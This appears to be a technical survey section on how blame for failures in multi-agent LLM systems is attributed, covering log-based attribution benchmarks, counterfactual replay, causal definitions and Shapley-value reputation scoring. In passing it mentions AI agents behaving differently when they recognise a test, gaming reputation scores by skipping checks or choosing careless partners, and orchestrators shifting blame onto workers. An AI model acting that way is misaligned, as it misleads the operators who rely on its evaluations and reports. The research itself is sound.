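Rotating agents gives some runs a worse team. If A and B could do all the work themselves, replacing one of them with C would cause about 24 more failures per 100 runs. An operator may prefer to rotate agents on tasks where failure does little harm, but the resulting estimates may not apply to more important tasks. Rotation also does little about shared errors if all the available agents run on the same model.

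**Testing agents alone** removes their partners from the record. It also allows a team's reliability to be estimated from evidence about its members. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) did this for a system in which three copies of an agent vote. A reliability range calculated from separate evidence on each copy agreed, to within an order of magnitude, with one based on the votes themselves. However, the calculation left out a fallback rule for cases with only two copies, and that rule caused the voting system's only failure. Such estimates therefore need a correct model of how the agents combine, as well as good evidence about each one.

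Solo tests also don't measure how well an agent cooperates. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that models which did very well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves. When two different models were paired, the result depended heavily on which one started the conversation. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separated the difficulty of combining partial information from that of working with a partner. A single agent given both partners' information scored 93–99% of its normal score, and coordination accounted for 80–86% of the loss in pairs. An agent's solo score can therefore be accurate and still overstate how useful it will be in a team. A compromise is to test each candidate with the same well-understood partner, which includes cooperation in the test but holds the partner's influence constant.

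**Tasks with known answers** let an operator grade an agent during normal work, ideally by checking its own step as well as the final result. They cost money to prepare and run, and they produce no new results for the client. Grading a reliable agent takes many such tasks because it rarely makes errors. The 67-model test used 330 mathematics problems, but all the models failed together on only 17, so the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. The tasks must also look like real ones, since an agent that recognises a test could take more care with it.

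Some checks can find errors without a known answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model to judge two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers.

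## Can the agent at fault be found by reading the log?

Reading the log of a failed run often reveals the agent at fault, but not reliably. The better methods of 2026 identify the right agent in about 60–67% of naturally occurring failures, and the right step in between a quarter and a half of them.

A trace, unlike a record of only successes and failures, lets a person or a language model search what the agents did for the mistake. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible. Researchers measure agent accuracy, the share of failures in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because an agent may act many times in one run. Naming the right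 agent is enough for a reputation score, but a method that picked the wrong step named the agent by luck, and the agent's operator can learn little from the result.

### The definitions of fault disagree

Most later work builds on a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call an error decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged. If several errors qualify, they treat the earliest as the decisive one.

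In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, failure becomes inevitable only when that agent lets it through.

Suppose a Researcher invents a figure and a Reviewer, whose job is to check facts, approves it. The Researcher is at fault under the first definition, because its step came first and correcting it would have saved the run, but the Reviewer is at fault under the second.

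Both agents did something wrong, but each definition blames only one of them. Under the first, a Reviewer can approve everything and never be at fault for errors that began elsewhere. Under the second, a Researcher that invents figures is never at fault as long as it always works with a Reviewer. If the Reviewer catches the invention, the run succeeds, and if not, the Reviewer is blamed. A score meant to forecast each agent's conduct would have to record both errors. The second definition also depends on the Reviewer's assigned duty, so it could blame a Reviewer that had no access to the Researcher's sources.

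Two unrelated errors in one run cause a different problem. Zhang's group assume that correcting an error makes the later steps correct too. Under this assumption, if A errs and C later makes a separate mistake, correcting A's step also removes C's mistake, and A gets all the blame. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step. If C then repeats its mistake, neither correction alone saves the run, so no step is decisive.

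In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fill this gap by choosing the error whose correction would most improve the result. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and an assistant made up a solution from them. Correcting either of the first two steps would have helped but not fully solved the problem, so the assistant's step counts as decisive.

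All these definitions depend on what would have happened in a run that never took place. As *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges, a language model that only reads the log can't test whether a correction would have worked, so it has to estimate.

### Complete logs help, but experts still disagree

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the failures, a program had assembled the team of agents for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive errors and were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgements. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

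The researchers then had language models do the same job in three ways. A model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for the step where it made the mistake. Wang and colleagues note that step accuracy on this benchmark averaged about 15% for logs of ten steps and fell almost to zero as logs approached 100 steps.

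Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes it impossible to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of its cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore includes each agent's instructions and inputs, its outputs and tool use, and a description of the whole system. It contains 220 failed traces from 380 runs of three systems. Two of the systems are teams of agents, and the third, SWE-Agent, is a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

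Several experts labelled the failures independently, then settled the uncertain cases together. Krippendorff's alpha for their first labels was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So people disagree about some failures even with complete traces, and some of the automated methods' answers that were counted as errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous run.

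The table shows the results for a language model that could search the trace for the information it needed.

| What the model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace and the correct answer to the task | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete trace, but not the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Correct answer, but not the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Correct answer, but neither the inputs nor the description of the system | 54% | 17% |

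Compared with the last row, the complete trace raised agent accuracy by about a fifth and step accuracy by about three quarters. This makes sense because someone who can't see what an agent received can't tell whether it made a mistake itself or repeated one. Counterfactual replay, which re-runs the task from a suspected step, raised step accuracy only to 33.3% and agent accuracy to 66.7%.

### How newer methods trace an error to its source

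Several methods from 2026 try to separate the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. One of them, *CoLFA* (2026), is based on the observation that wrong content at a step does not prove that the decisive error happened there.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, do this by auditing handoffs, the points at which one step uses information from another. Their method has three stages:

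1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. The model examines how the step used its most likely sources, at most two of them. It may find that the step used a source faithfully, that it passed on or repaired an existing error, or that it committed a "breach", such as misreading the source or treating an unverified claim as fact.
3. The model reads the whole trace again together with these findings and names the decisive step, which may be one without any finding.

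In one log, code correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The audit should clear the step that ran the code and identify the misreading as the breach.

The audit findings raised step accuracy by 2.4–3.4 percentage points on the four datasets where Guo and colleagues tested their effect. But a single finding is weak evidence. On Who&When, only 11.9% of steps where the audit found a breach were decisive, compared with 5.2% of steps where it found none. A scorer who marked agents down for every breach would often penalize them for steps that did not decide the outcome.

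*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the type of error rather than the agent. It turns each of 14 error types into a hypothesis, for example that some agent deviated from the task requirements. A language model then judges whether the whole trace supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model looks for the agent or agents responsible only if the trace supports the hypothesis. This should help with failures that no single agent's messages reveal, such as poor coordination between two agents.

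The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that were right with the share of agents at fault that the method found. On a benchmark called Aegis-Bench, the method raised GPT-4.1's score for naming the agents at fault from 37 to 50. On Who&When, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 56 to 43, although the model got slightly better at identifying the type of error. So a model may identify the type of error correctly and still blame the wrong agent. Scores for getting both the agent and the error type right stayed below 13 out of 100, even after training.

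Wang and colleagues have a language model draw a graph of which steps depended on which, then predict how correcting steps near the suspected error would change the result. Jin and colleagues train a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it processes the trace, to rank steps by how likely they are to be the decisive one.

### A rule that reads nothing can score well

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a guess would do. Naagarajan and Streif studied failed runs by customer-service agents in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). In three of their datasets, always blaming the last step was right in 67–96% of failures and beat every method they tested on those datasets.

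In most of those failures, the agent gave up, often by handing the customer over to a human. No action had made the task impossible, so strictly there was no decisive step. By convention, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, and that point is usually at the end. When they kept only the failures in which replay confirmed a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

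The labels also made some models look worse than they were. Much of one model's apparent error on one of the datasets came from a different definition of the decisive step. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% when the researchers told it that giving up counted as that step.

These runs involved single agents, but the problem could be more serious in a team, where each agent often has a fixed place in the sequence. A method that always picked the last step would do very well on such a benchmark, but in a pipeline that ends with a Reviewer, it would attribute every failure to the Reviewer.

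Position matters less on Who&When. Naming the first step is right in 16% of failures by the program-assembled teams, and naming the last step is right in 12% of Magentic-One's. Even so, Zhang and colleagues' best step accuracy on Magentic-One was 8.8%, which is below the rule. The newer methods clearly beat it:

| Step accuracy on Who&When | Program-assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position (Naagarajan and Streif) | 16% | 12% |
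| GPT-5.6 Luna reading step by step (Jin and colleagues) | 32% | 19% |
| DCFA with the best model for each column (Wang and colleagues) | 53% | 24% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | 54% | 31% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, DCFA uses the correct answer to the task, while BLADE does not. On the two agent teams in TraceElephant, ReCast reached 36% and 27%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

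Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which researchers insert an error into a run. BLADE found the inserted step in 81% of the benchmark's Magentic-One runs, and ReCast reached 91% on the text part of the benchmark after training on some of it. But random guessing was right 26% of the time there, compared with 6% on natural Magentic-One failures. Guo and colleagues also found that a leftover record revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, and they removed it before testing. An operator whose agents fail naturally should expect results closer to those in the table.

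### Some failures have no single culprit

Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by one customer-service agent and could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66, or 11%. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. With a different agent and other tasks, the share reached 87%, so an operator can't assume in advance whether most failures will have a decisive step that replay can confirm. The researchers also cite a collection of 143 traces in which 81% contained more than one error, with an average of four. When a trace contains several errors, choosing one as the cause is partly a matter of convention.

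In other cases, nobody made an error, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. In one of their examples, many shopping agents each switch to the cheapest supplier. The sudden demand leads that supplier to raise its price, all the agents switch to the next one, and the cycle repeats. Each agent did what its user wanted, and correcting any one of them would change almost nothing.

Better records can't solve this problem, and Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together. If a scorer then lowers every participant's score, that brings back the contamination that attribution was supposed to remove. It would make more sense to record the failure against the combination of agents, as a warning about using them together, and leave their individual scores alone. Reid and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which people or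 roles are accountable for a system. That settles who must remedy the harm but provides no evidence about how well any agent works.

Many attribution methods cannot return "nobody" as a result. BLADE and ReCast always select the step most likely to be at fault, even when that likelihood is low. Adding the option may not be enough. In the experiments in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents that reported a defect could leave its origin blank, but they did so in only 0.2–0.3% of reports.

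### What attribution errors cost an innocent agent

Suppose agents A, B and C complete 333 runs together. A and B never err, and C ruins 100 runs. If attribution is right 66% of the time and the wrong attributions are split equally between A and B, C is blamed for 66 failures and A and B for 17 each. A and B then each have a recorded error rate of 5% instead of zero, and C has one of 20% instead of 30%.

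This is still much better than counting every failure against every member, which would blame A for all 100. But the result depends on the log. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was 59% without the correct answer, which would leave A and B each blamed for about 20 failures. Accuracy was 54% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, which would raise that number to 23.

If the errors really are random, a scorer can correct for them. An agent that truly caused x of the 100 failures can expect

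charges = 0.66·x + 0.17·(100 − x) = 17 + 0.49·x

The scorer subtracts 17 from the number of charges and divides by 0.49, which gives 0 for A and 100 for C. With 100 failures, the corrected figure for A has a standard error of about 8 failures due to chance, but this error shrinks relative to the total with more runs. Even without the correction, C has by far the worst record.

Systematic errors are more harmful because they repeatedly blame the same agent. If all 34 wrong accusations fell on A, the attribution method would still be 66% accurate, but A would appear to cause about half as many failures as C, and B would appear to cause none. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the design of the system, the type of agent and the position of the step, so the 17–17 split is probably optimistic.

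*Audit Without Verification* describes an extreme case in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the first agent in the chain as the origin of a missing document 95% of the time, wherever the document had actually gone missing. Which document was missing made almost no difference, and the researchers also rejected the explanation that agents were shifting blame away from themselves. GPT-4.1 Mini's accusations contained about 2% of the information needed to identify the true origin, compared with about 31% for Claude's.

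If A came first in such a chain, it would be blamed for about 95 of C's 100 failures and look far worse than C. More runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The correction for random errors would not work either, because A would be blamed about 95 times whether or not it was at fault.

Bias can also depend on who assigns the blame. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a bias that language models share with people. They tend to blame circumstances for their own failures but blame the actor for failures they observe. An orchestrator that assigns blame for its own team's failures might therefore excuse its plan and fault the workers.

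Rotating agents between positions can help, but only if they can do each other's jobs. If A and C take turns at the front of the chain, a bias against the first position affects both equally. An operator can also test the method by inserting known errors at different points and checking which agents it wrongly identifies as the source. Inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones, so the test may overestimate accuracy, but it would expose a method that nearly always picks the same position.

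The people who built these methods mostly want to help developers repair their systems. A developer who checks a wrong guess loses some time but can then discard it. If the same guess goes into a reputation score, it may stay on an innocent agent's record without anyone looking at it again. Wang and colleagues warn against using DCFA as "an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability" and want people to review its results.

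## Can re-running the task with one step changed show who caused the failure?

Re-running a failed task with one agent's step changed can show whether a different action would have prevented the failure, while someone who only reads the log has to guess. The re-run is weaker evidence about who was at fault, because changing any one of several agents' steps may prevent the same failure, and because some runs succeed on a second attempt without any change.

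The method, counterfactual replay, has four stages:

1. Restore everything to its state just before the chosen step, including files, databases and the messages each agent had received.
2. Change that step, either by letting the same agent decide again or by inserting a different action.
3. Let every later step run again without further interference.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often the run succeeds. Language models choose their output partly at random, so a single re-run could succeed or fail by chance.

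### Redrawing an innocent agent's step can also save the run

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) mainly changes a step by redrawing it, which means asking the same model to decide again from the same information. If the reruns often succeed, the outcome was sensitive to that decision.

But re-running a step also re-runs every step after it. Suppose A, C and B work in that order, with their usual error rates of 5%, 30% and 5%, and a run fails because C made a mistake.

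| Step redrawn | Agents that act again | Runs that now succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A's | A, C and B | 63% |
| C's | C and B | 67% |
| B's | B | 0% |

Redrawing A's step saves 63% of runs, even though A did nothing wrong, because C also gets another try. The figures for A and C are so close that it would take thousands of re-runs to tell them apart, so the size of the effect is little help in finding which agent caused the failure.

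Shah's solution is to choose the latest step with a statistically significant effect. Here that is C's step, since nothing B does can save the run once C has erred. Shah tested the rule on small simulated processes with a known cause. In a three-step process where the middle step determined the outcome, the rule picked that step. The rule still needs testing on real teams of agents.

The rule can pick a Reviewer that let an error through, as can the definition that places fault at the point where failure became inevitable. If B normally caught half of C's mistakes, redrawing B's step would prevent failure in half the re-runs, and the rule would pick B. With too few re-runs, B's effect might not show up, and the rule could pick C instead.

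### A second chance or a better agent

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) substitutes a corrected action instead of sampling the original action again. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three corrections, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. If several work, the method keeps the one that changes the least.

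Redrawing tests whether the agent was unlucky, and substitution tests whether a better agent would have saved the run. The answers can differ:

| What happened | Success after redrawing C's step | Success after correcting C's step |
|---|---|---|
| C made a mistake it makes 30% of the time | 67% | 95% |
| C made a mistake it makes every time on this task | 0% | 95% |
| C was right, and B made a mistake it makes every time | 0% | 0% |

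Redrawing C's step fixes the failure 0% of the time both when C always fails at this task and when C is innocent, so a scorer who relied on redrawing alone would miss an agent's most persistent faults. Redrawing does give some idea of how often C makes this mistake, which helps predict its future work. Substitution can't show this, because it compares C with an agent that already knows what to do.

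CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (43%), but these were runs by single agents. The evidence is weaker for the two benchmarks that required web search, where a language model predicted whether each correction would work and nobody re-ran the task. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs per benchmark by hand and judged about 91% of the predicted successes to be correct on one benchmark and 86% on the other. The model proposing corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on one search benchmark fell from 22% to about 1%. On programming tasks, where tests can check the result, withholding the answer did not lower the repair rate.

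Counting a step as responsible if at least one of three re-runs succeeds could also put the blame on the wrong agent when later agents act at random. In the example with A, C and B, A's step was already right, but "correcting" it would still produce at least one success in three tries 96% of the time, because C would get three new chances.

### Did the repair work, or was the second attempt lucky?

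In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much outcomes vary without any repair. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. When they re-ran those tasks from the beginning, the same failure came back in only 68% of attempts. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

One of the failed tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents couldn't find the weather data. In a re-run, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but admitted that it was based on general patterns. So the re-run passed even though the agents still lacked the data.

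Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to distinguish real repairs from lucky reruns. Their agents work alone in a simulated back office of an online shop, handling tasks such as refunds and product recalls. A diagnosing model reads the log of a failed run, names one step and supplies one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that action by itself, five times. For the placebo, the agent repeats its original action at the same step and again continues five times. The diagnosis's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

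The researchers used 62 failures on tasks that the agents consistently failed. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the weakest raised it by 32, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

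Success depended heavily on which step was changed. In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with one for the placebo. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three for the placebo.

Agreement between models was a poor guide to which diagnoses would work. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models chose most often in 87% of failures, more than any other model, but ranked only eighth at repairing them. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures twice, it chose a different step the second time in about a quarter of them.

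Even a repair that works reliably may not change the step that caused the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy and making it pay the right amount both count as successful repairs. If two different agents had taken those steps, the replay would show that either could have saved the run, but not which was to blame.

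### When "would it have failed without this?" is the wrong test

Re-running the task with one step changed applies what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews cases in which the test gives the wrong answer, and all of them can arise among agents.

If agents A and C each make a mistake that would have ruined the run on its own, the run still fails when only one mistake is corrected. Changing one step at a time therefore doesn't show that either agent caused the failure.

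Re-running the task with one step changed can fail to show who caused the failure when another agent would have made the same error later. Suppose a billing agent pays a wrong refund, and a backup agent that misread the same rule would have paid the same refund an hour later. Correcting the billing agent's error in the re-run still leaves the customer with the wrong amount, so the test doesn't identify the billing agent as the cause. In Halpern's version, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

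Re-running the task with one step changed can implicate too many agents when the failure is an omission. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient, the patient stays ill, but any of the other 99 doctors in the hospital could also have given the treatment. In the AI Village, agents spent days looking for a contact list that did not exist. Any of them could have reported that it was missing, but only Claude Sonnet had the job of looking it up.

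Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles the first two cases. An event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some variation in which certain other events are changed. If C had done its step correctly, the result would have depended on A, so A's mistake is a cause. By the same reasoning, C's mistake is also a cause.

The definition limits which variations count, because otherwise the backup agent would be a cause too. It requires the event to be enough for the outcome even when intermediate events stay as they really were. The backup agent never paid a refund. If that had stayed the same and the billing agent had paid nothing, there would have been no wrong refund despite the backup agent's misreading, so the misreading was not a cause. An investigator can reach this conclusion only by knowing which agent's payment went through, which a trace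 that records only "refund paid" doesn't show.

Halpern later modified the definition. In the version used in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the investigator may hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. If two errors were each enough to produce the failure, neither counts as a cause by itself, but the two together do.

For omissions, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and leave other doctors' patients alone, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Halpern acknowledges that an investigator can rule out almost any cause by choosing a suitable ranking. An operator who defined each agent's duties after a failure could do this to protect a favoured agent, so it is safer to write the duties down beforehand.

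### Sharing responsibility among several errors

An event either is or isn't an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility,

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11, five other people must switch before one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

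In a pipeline that fails after any mistake, an agent that errs alone has a degree of 1. If two agents err, each has 1/2, and if three err, each has 1/3. When three copies of an agent vote on an answer, the degrees follow the election pattern. If two are wrong, each wrong copy has a degree of 1, and if all three are wrong, each has 1/2. The degrees do not have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does divide a fixed total.

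The degree of responsibility would be a poor basis for a reputation score. It counts A's mistake fully when its partners do well and only a third as much when both of them also err, even though A behaved the same way in both cases. A careless agent could therefore protect its score by working with other careless agents, which is another form of contamination. Counting each of A's mistakes in full makes more sense for predicting its future conduct.

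Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what an agent *should* have known, which would stop it from avoiding blame by skipping its checks.

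### Restoring a run exactly is difficult

All of this assumes that the replay starts from the same state the original run was in. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) compared several replay methods and found no reported measurement of how accurately any of them reproduced the original run. They also note that the TraceElephant replay, which improved step accuracy by only three percentage points, continued for just three steps after the change.

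Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran an experiment in which tools failed at random and a fixed script replaced the agent. They saved 24 states and restored them with the same random seed. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Saving the position removed all the differences. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The script retried failed calls and its final grade never changed, but a language model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure.

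Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays passed every check, 25 stopped at a difference in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token, and four ended with different data. Most of the text differences did not affect the final data, although an agent acting live might have responded to them. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 replays passed every check.

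An operator can detect many such problems by replaying the run unchanged and comparing it with the original. This is harder with models hosted by a provider, which Shah notes can give different outputs even at settings meant to remove randomness. Providers also update their models, so a re-run months after a failure may test a different agent from the one whose reputation is in question.

### Side effects, cost and partners that cannot take part

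An operator can't take back an email or repeat a bank transfer to see what would have happened. Shah uses simulated tools instead of ones with real side effects. Other services may also change between runs. In one case described by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia answered a request the first time but rejected it during the replay because there had been too many requests. Liu and Li (2026) conclude in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that text logs are not enough to restore hidden or changing parts of the environment.

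Testing every step takes a lot of work. The failed runs in ReplayRCA had 66 steps on average. Redrawing each step 20 times, with about half the run left to repeat each time, would take as much work as 660 complete runs. If redrawing has an effect at steps up to the decisive one but not at later ones, an operator can start in the middle and keep halving the range, testing about seven steps instead of 66. Reading the log first to pick a few suspects would also save work, but any culprit the reader overlooked would then go untested.

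When a team's agents belong to different companies, some may be unavailable for the re-run. Recorded outputs can replace the agents that acted before the changed step. Luan and colleagues restart the whole system and return the recorded results up to that point, checking that each request matches the original. Agents that acted afterwards must run live, because their recorded outputs responded to the original version of the step. Their operators may not want to pay for this, or to take part in a test that could make their agent look bad.

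An operator can test the last agent in a pipeline using the other agents' recorded outputs, but testing the first requires all its partners to take part. Replacing a missing partner with a different model would test a different team. A simpler option is to check the output the first agent handed over. This doesn't show whether a different output would have made the run succeed, but if the output was correct and complete, a replay may be unnecessary to clear the agent of blame.

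## How does the Shapley value divide credit and blame, and when does it mislead?

The Shapley value divides a team's result according to how much each member changes it, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. It misleads mainly when the calculation uses a poor replacement for an agent it leaves out. With one common replacement, a reliable agent and a careless one get the same share.

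Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, introduced the method in 1953. Imagine that the agents join a team one at a time. Each is credited with the change in the team's result at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders. In a team of n agents, agent i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs through every group that leaves out i, |S| is the number of agents in that group, and v is the result a group achieves. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i.

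No other method has all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole result (efficiency).
- Two agents that make the same difference to every group get the same share (symmetry).
- An agent that never makes a difference gets nothing (the dummy property).
- If a result is the sum of two others, such as the scores on two tasks, so are the shares (additivity).

### If a missing agent stops the work, all shares are equal

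In the earlier example, A and B are each 95% reliable and C is 70% reliable, so 63% of runs succeed. If a run fails whenever an agent is missing, every incomplete group has a value of 0. The agent that joins last raises the success rate from 0 to 0.63 and gets all the credit in that order. Each agent comes last in a third of the orders, so each receives 0.21.

C makes six times as many mistakes as A but gets the same credit by symmetry, because the run needs all three agents and each makes the same difference by being there. A's share still depends on its partners. It would be 0.29 if another agent at 95% replaced C, and 0.16 if A worked with two agents like C. These shares are the team success rates given earlier divided by three, so they are still contaminated by the partners' performance.

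### Comparing each agent with a flawless one

Now suppose a flawless agent fills every empty place. The total to divide is the failure rate of 0.368, and each agent that joins replaces a flawless one. If C joins first, the failure rate rises from 0 to 0.30. It then rises to 0.335 when A joins and to 0.368 when B joins. The table gives the increase each agent causes in each order.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
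|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.271 |
| A, C, B | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.285 |
| B, A, C | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.271 |
| B, C, A | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.285 |
| C, A, B | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.300 |
| C, B, A | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.300 |
| Average | 0.0415 | 0.0415 | 0.285 |

In a pipeline like this one, the Shapley value divides the blame for each failed run equally among the agents that erred in it, as the degree of responsibility does. A's blame is slightly below its error rate of 5% because another agent also erred in some of the runs where A did.

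A's partners therefore still affect its score a little, but now bad partners make A look better. A's blame would be 0.048 beside two agents at 95% and 0.037 beside two agents like C. A's own error rate would again be the better basis for a reputation score, and anyone who can do this calculation already knows that rate.

### The reference behaviour decides the answer

The two calculations differ only in the reference behaviour, which is what an agent's conduct is compared with. In the example, the reference could also be an average agent that is right 85% of the time, or the best agent available for each step. The best available agents might be no better than A and B at their own steps and, if C's step is hard, only 75% reliable at that one.

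| What fills an empty place | A | B | C | Total divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the run fails | +0.211 | +0.211 | +0.211 | +0.632 |
| An average agent | +0.070 | +0.070 | −0.122 | +0.018 |
| The best available agent | 0 | 0 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| A flawless agent | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.285 | −0.368 |

Depending on the row, C is as valuable as A or the source of three quarters of the failures, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. The first row shows what the team would lose if an agent left, which may matter for payment. A client deciding whether to keep C needs the second or third row. The last row helps a developer find where failures arise, but it counts the difficulty of C's step against C. If no agent succeeds at that step more than 75% of the time, most of C's 0.285 is due to the task.

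Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) discuss the same choice of reference for training teams of language models in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*. A reference that is too weak makes specialists look more valuable than they are, and one that is too strong hides real contributions. They suggest using either a minimal stand-in for each role, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table, or a smaller model of the same kind, which gives an agent credit only for what it adds to the basic skill.

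The choice of reference behaviour matters in real teams too. Lu and colleagues found that removing agents and swapping their models led to very different divisions of credit. A scorer who uses Shapley values therefore needs to justify the reference behaviour separately, and should settle on it before seeing whom it favours.

### Some reasonable demands conflict

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic take the best possible conduct as their reference in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. The total blame is the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it did achieve. They prove that no method can meet all of the following demands:

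1. It distributes the whole gap.
2. It treats agents equally if they contribute equally to the gap.
3. It assigns no blame to an agent that makes no difference to any group.
4. It never increases an agent's blame for a change that leaves the team doing as well or better while the others stay the same.

The Shapley value meets the first three and fails the fourth. Suppose a successful run scores 1, a failed run scores 0, and a Researcher errs in 30% of runs. A Reviewer can catch every error, but checking takes 0.2 off the score. The team averages 0.70 without checks and 0.80 with them, so the Reviewer should check. The best possible team would have a flawless Researcher and no checks, and would score 1.

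| | Team's result | Researcher's blame | Reviewer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Reviewer does not check | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The Reviewer checks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the Reviewer does the right thing and runs the checks, its own blame doubles and the Researcher's falls by more than half. This happens because half of the calculation is based on a hypothetical flawless Researcher, on whom the checks would be wasted.

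Triantafyllou and colleagues observed this effect in a simulation in which one agent steered a figure across a grid and another could overrule it but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the second agent's blame was not at its lowest when it planned with a correct picture of its partner. A reputation score based on the Shapley value could therefore discourage agents from making up for a weak partner.

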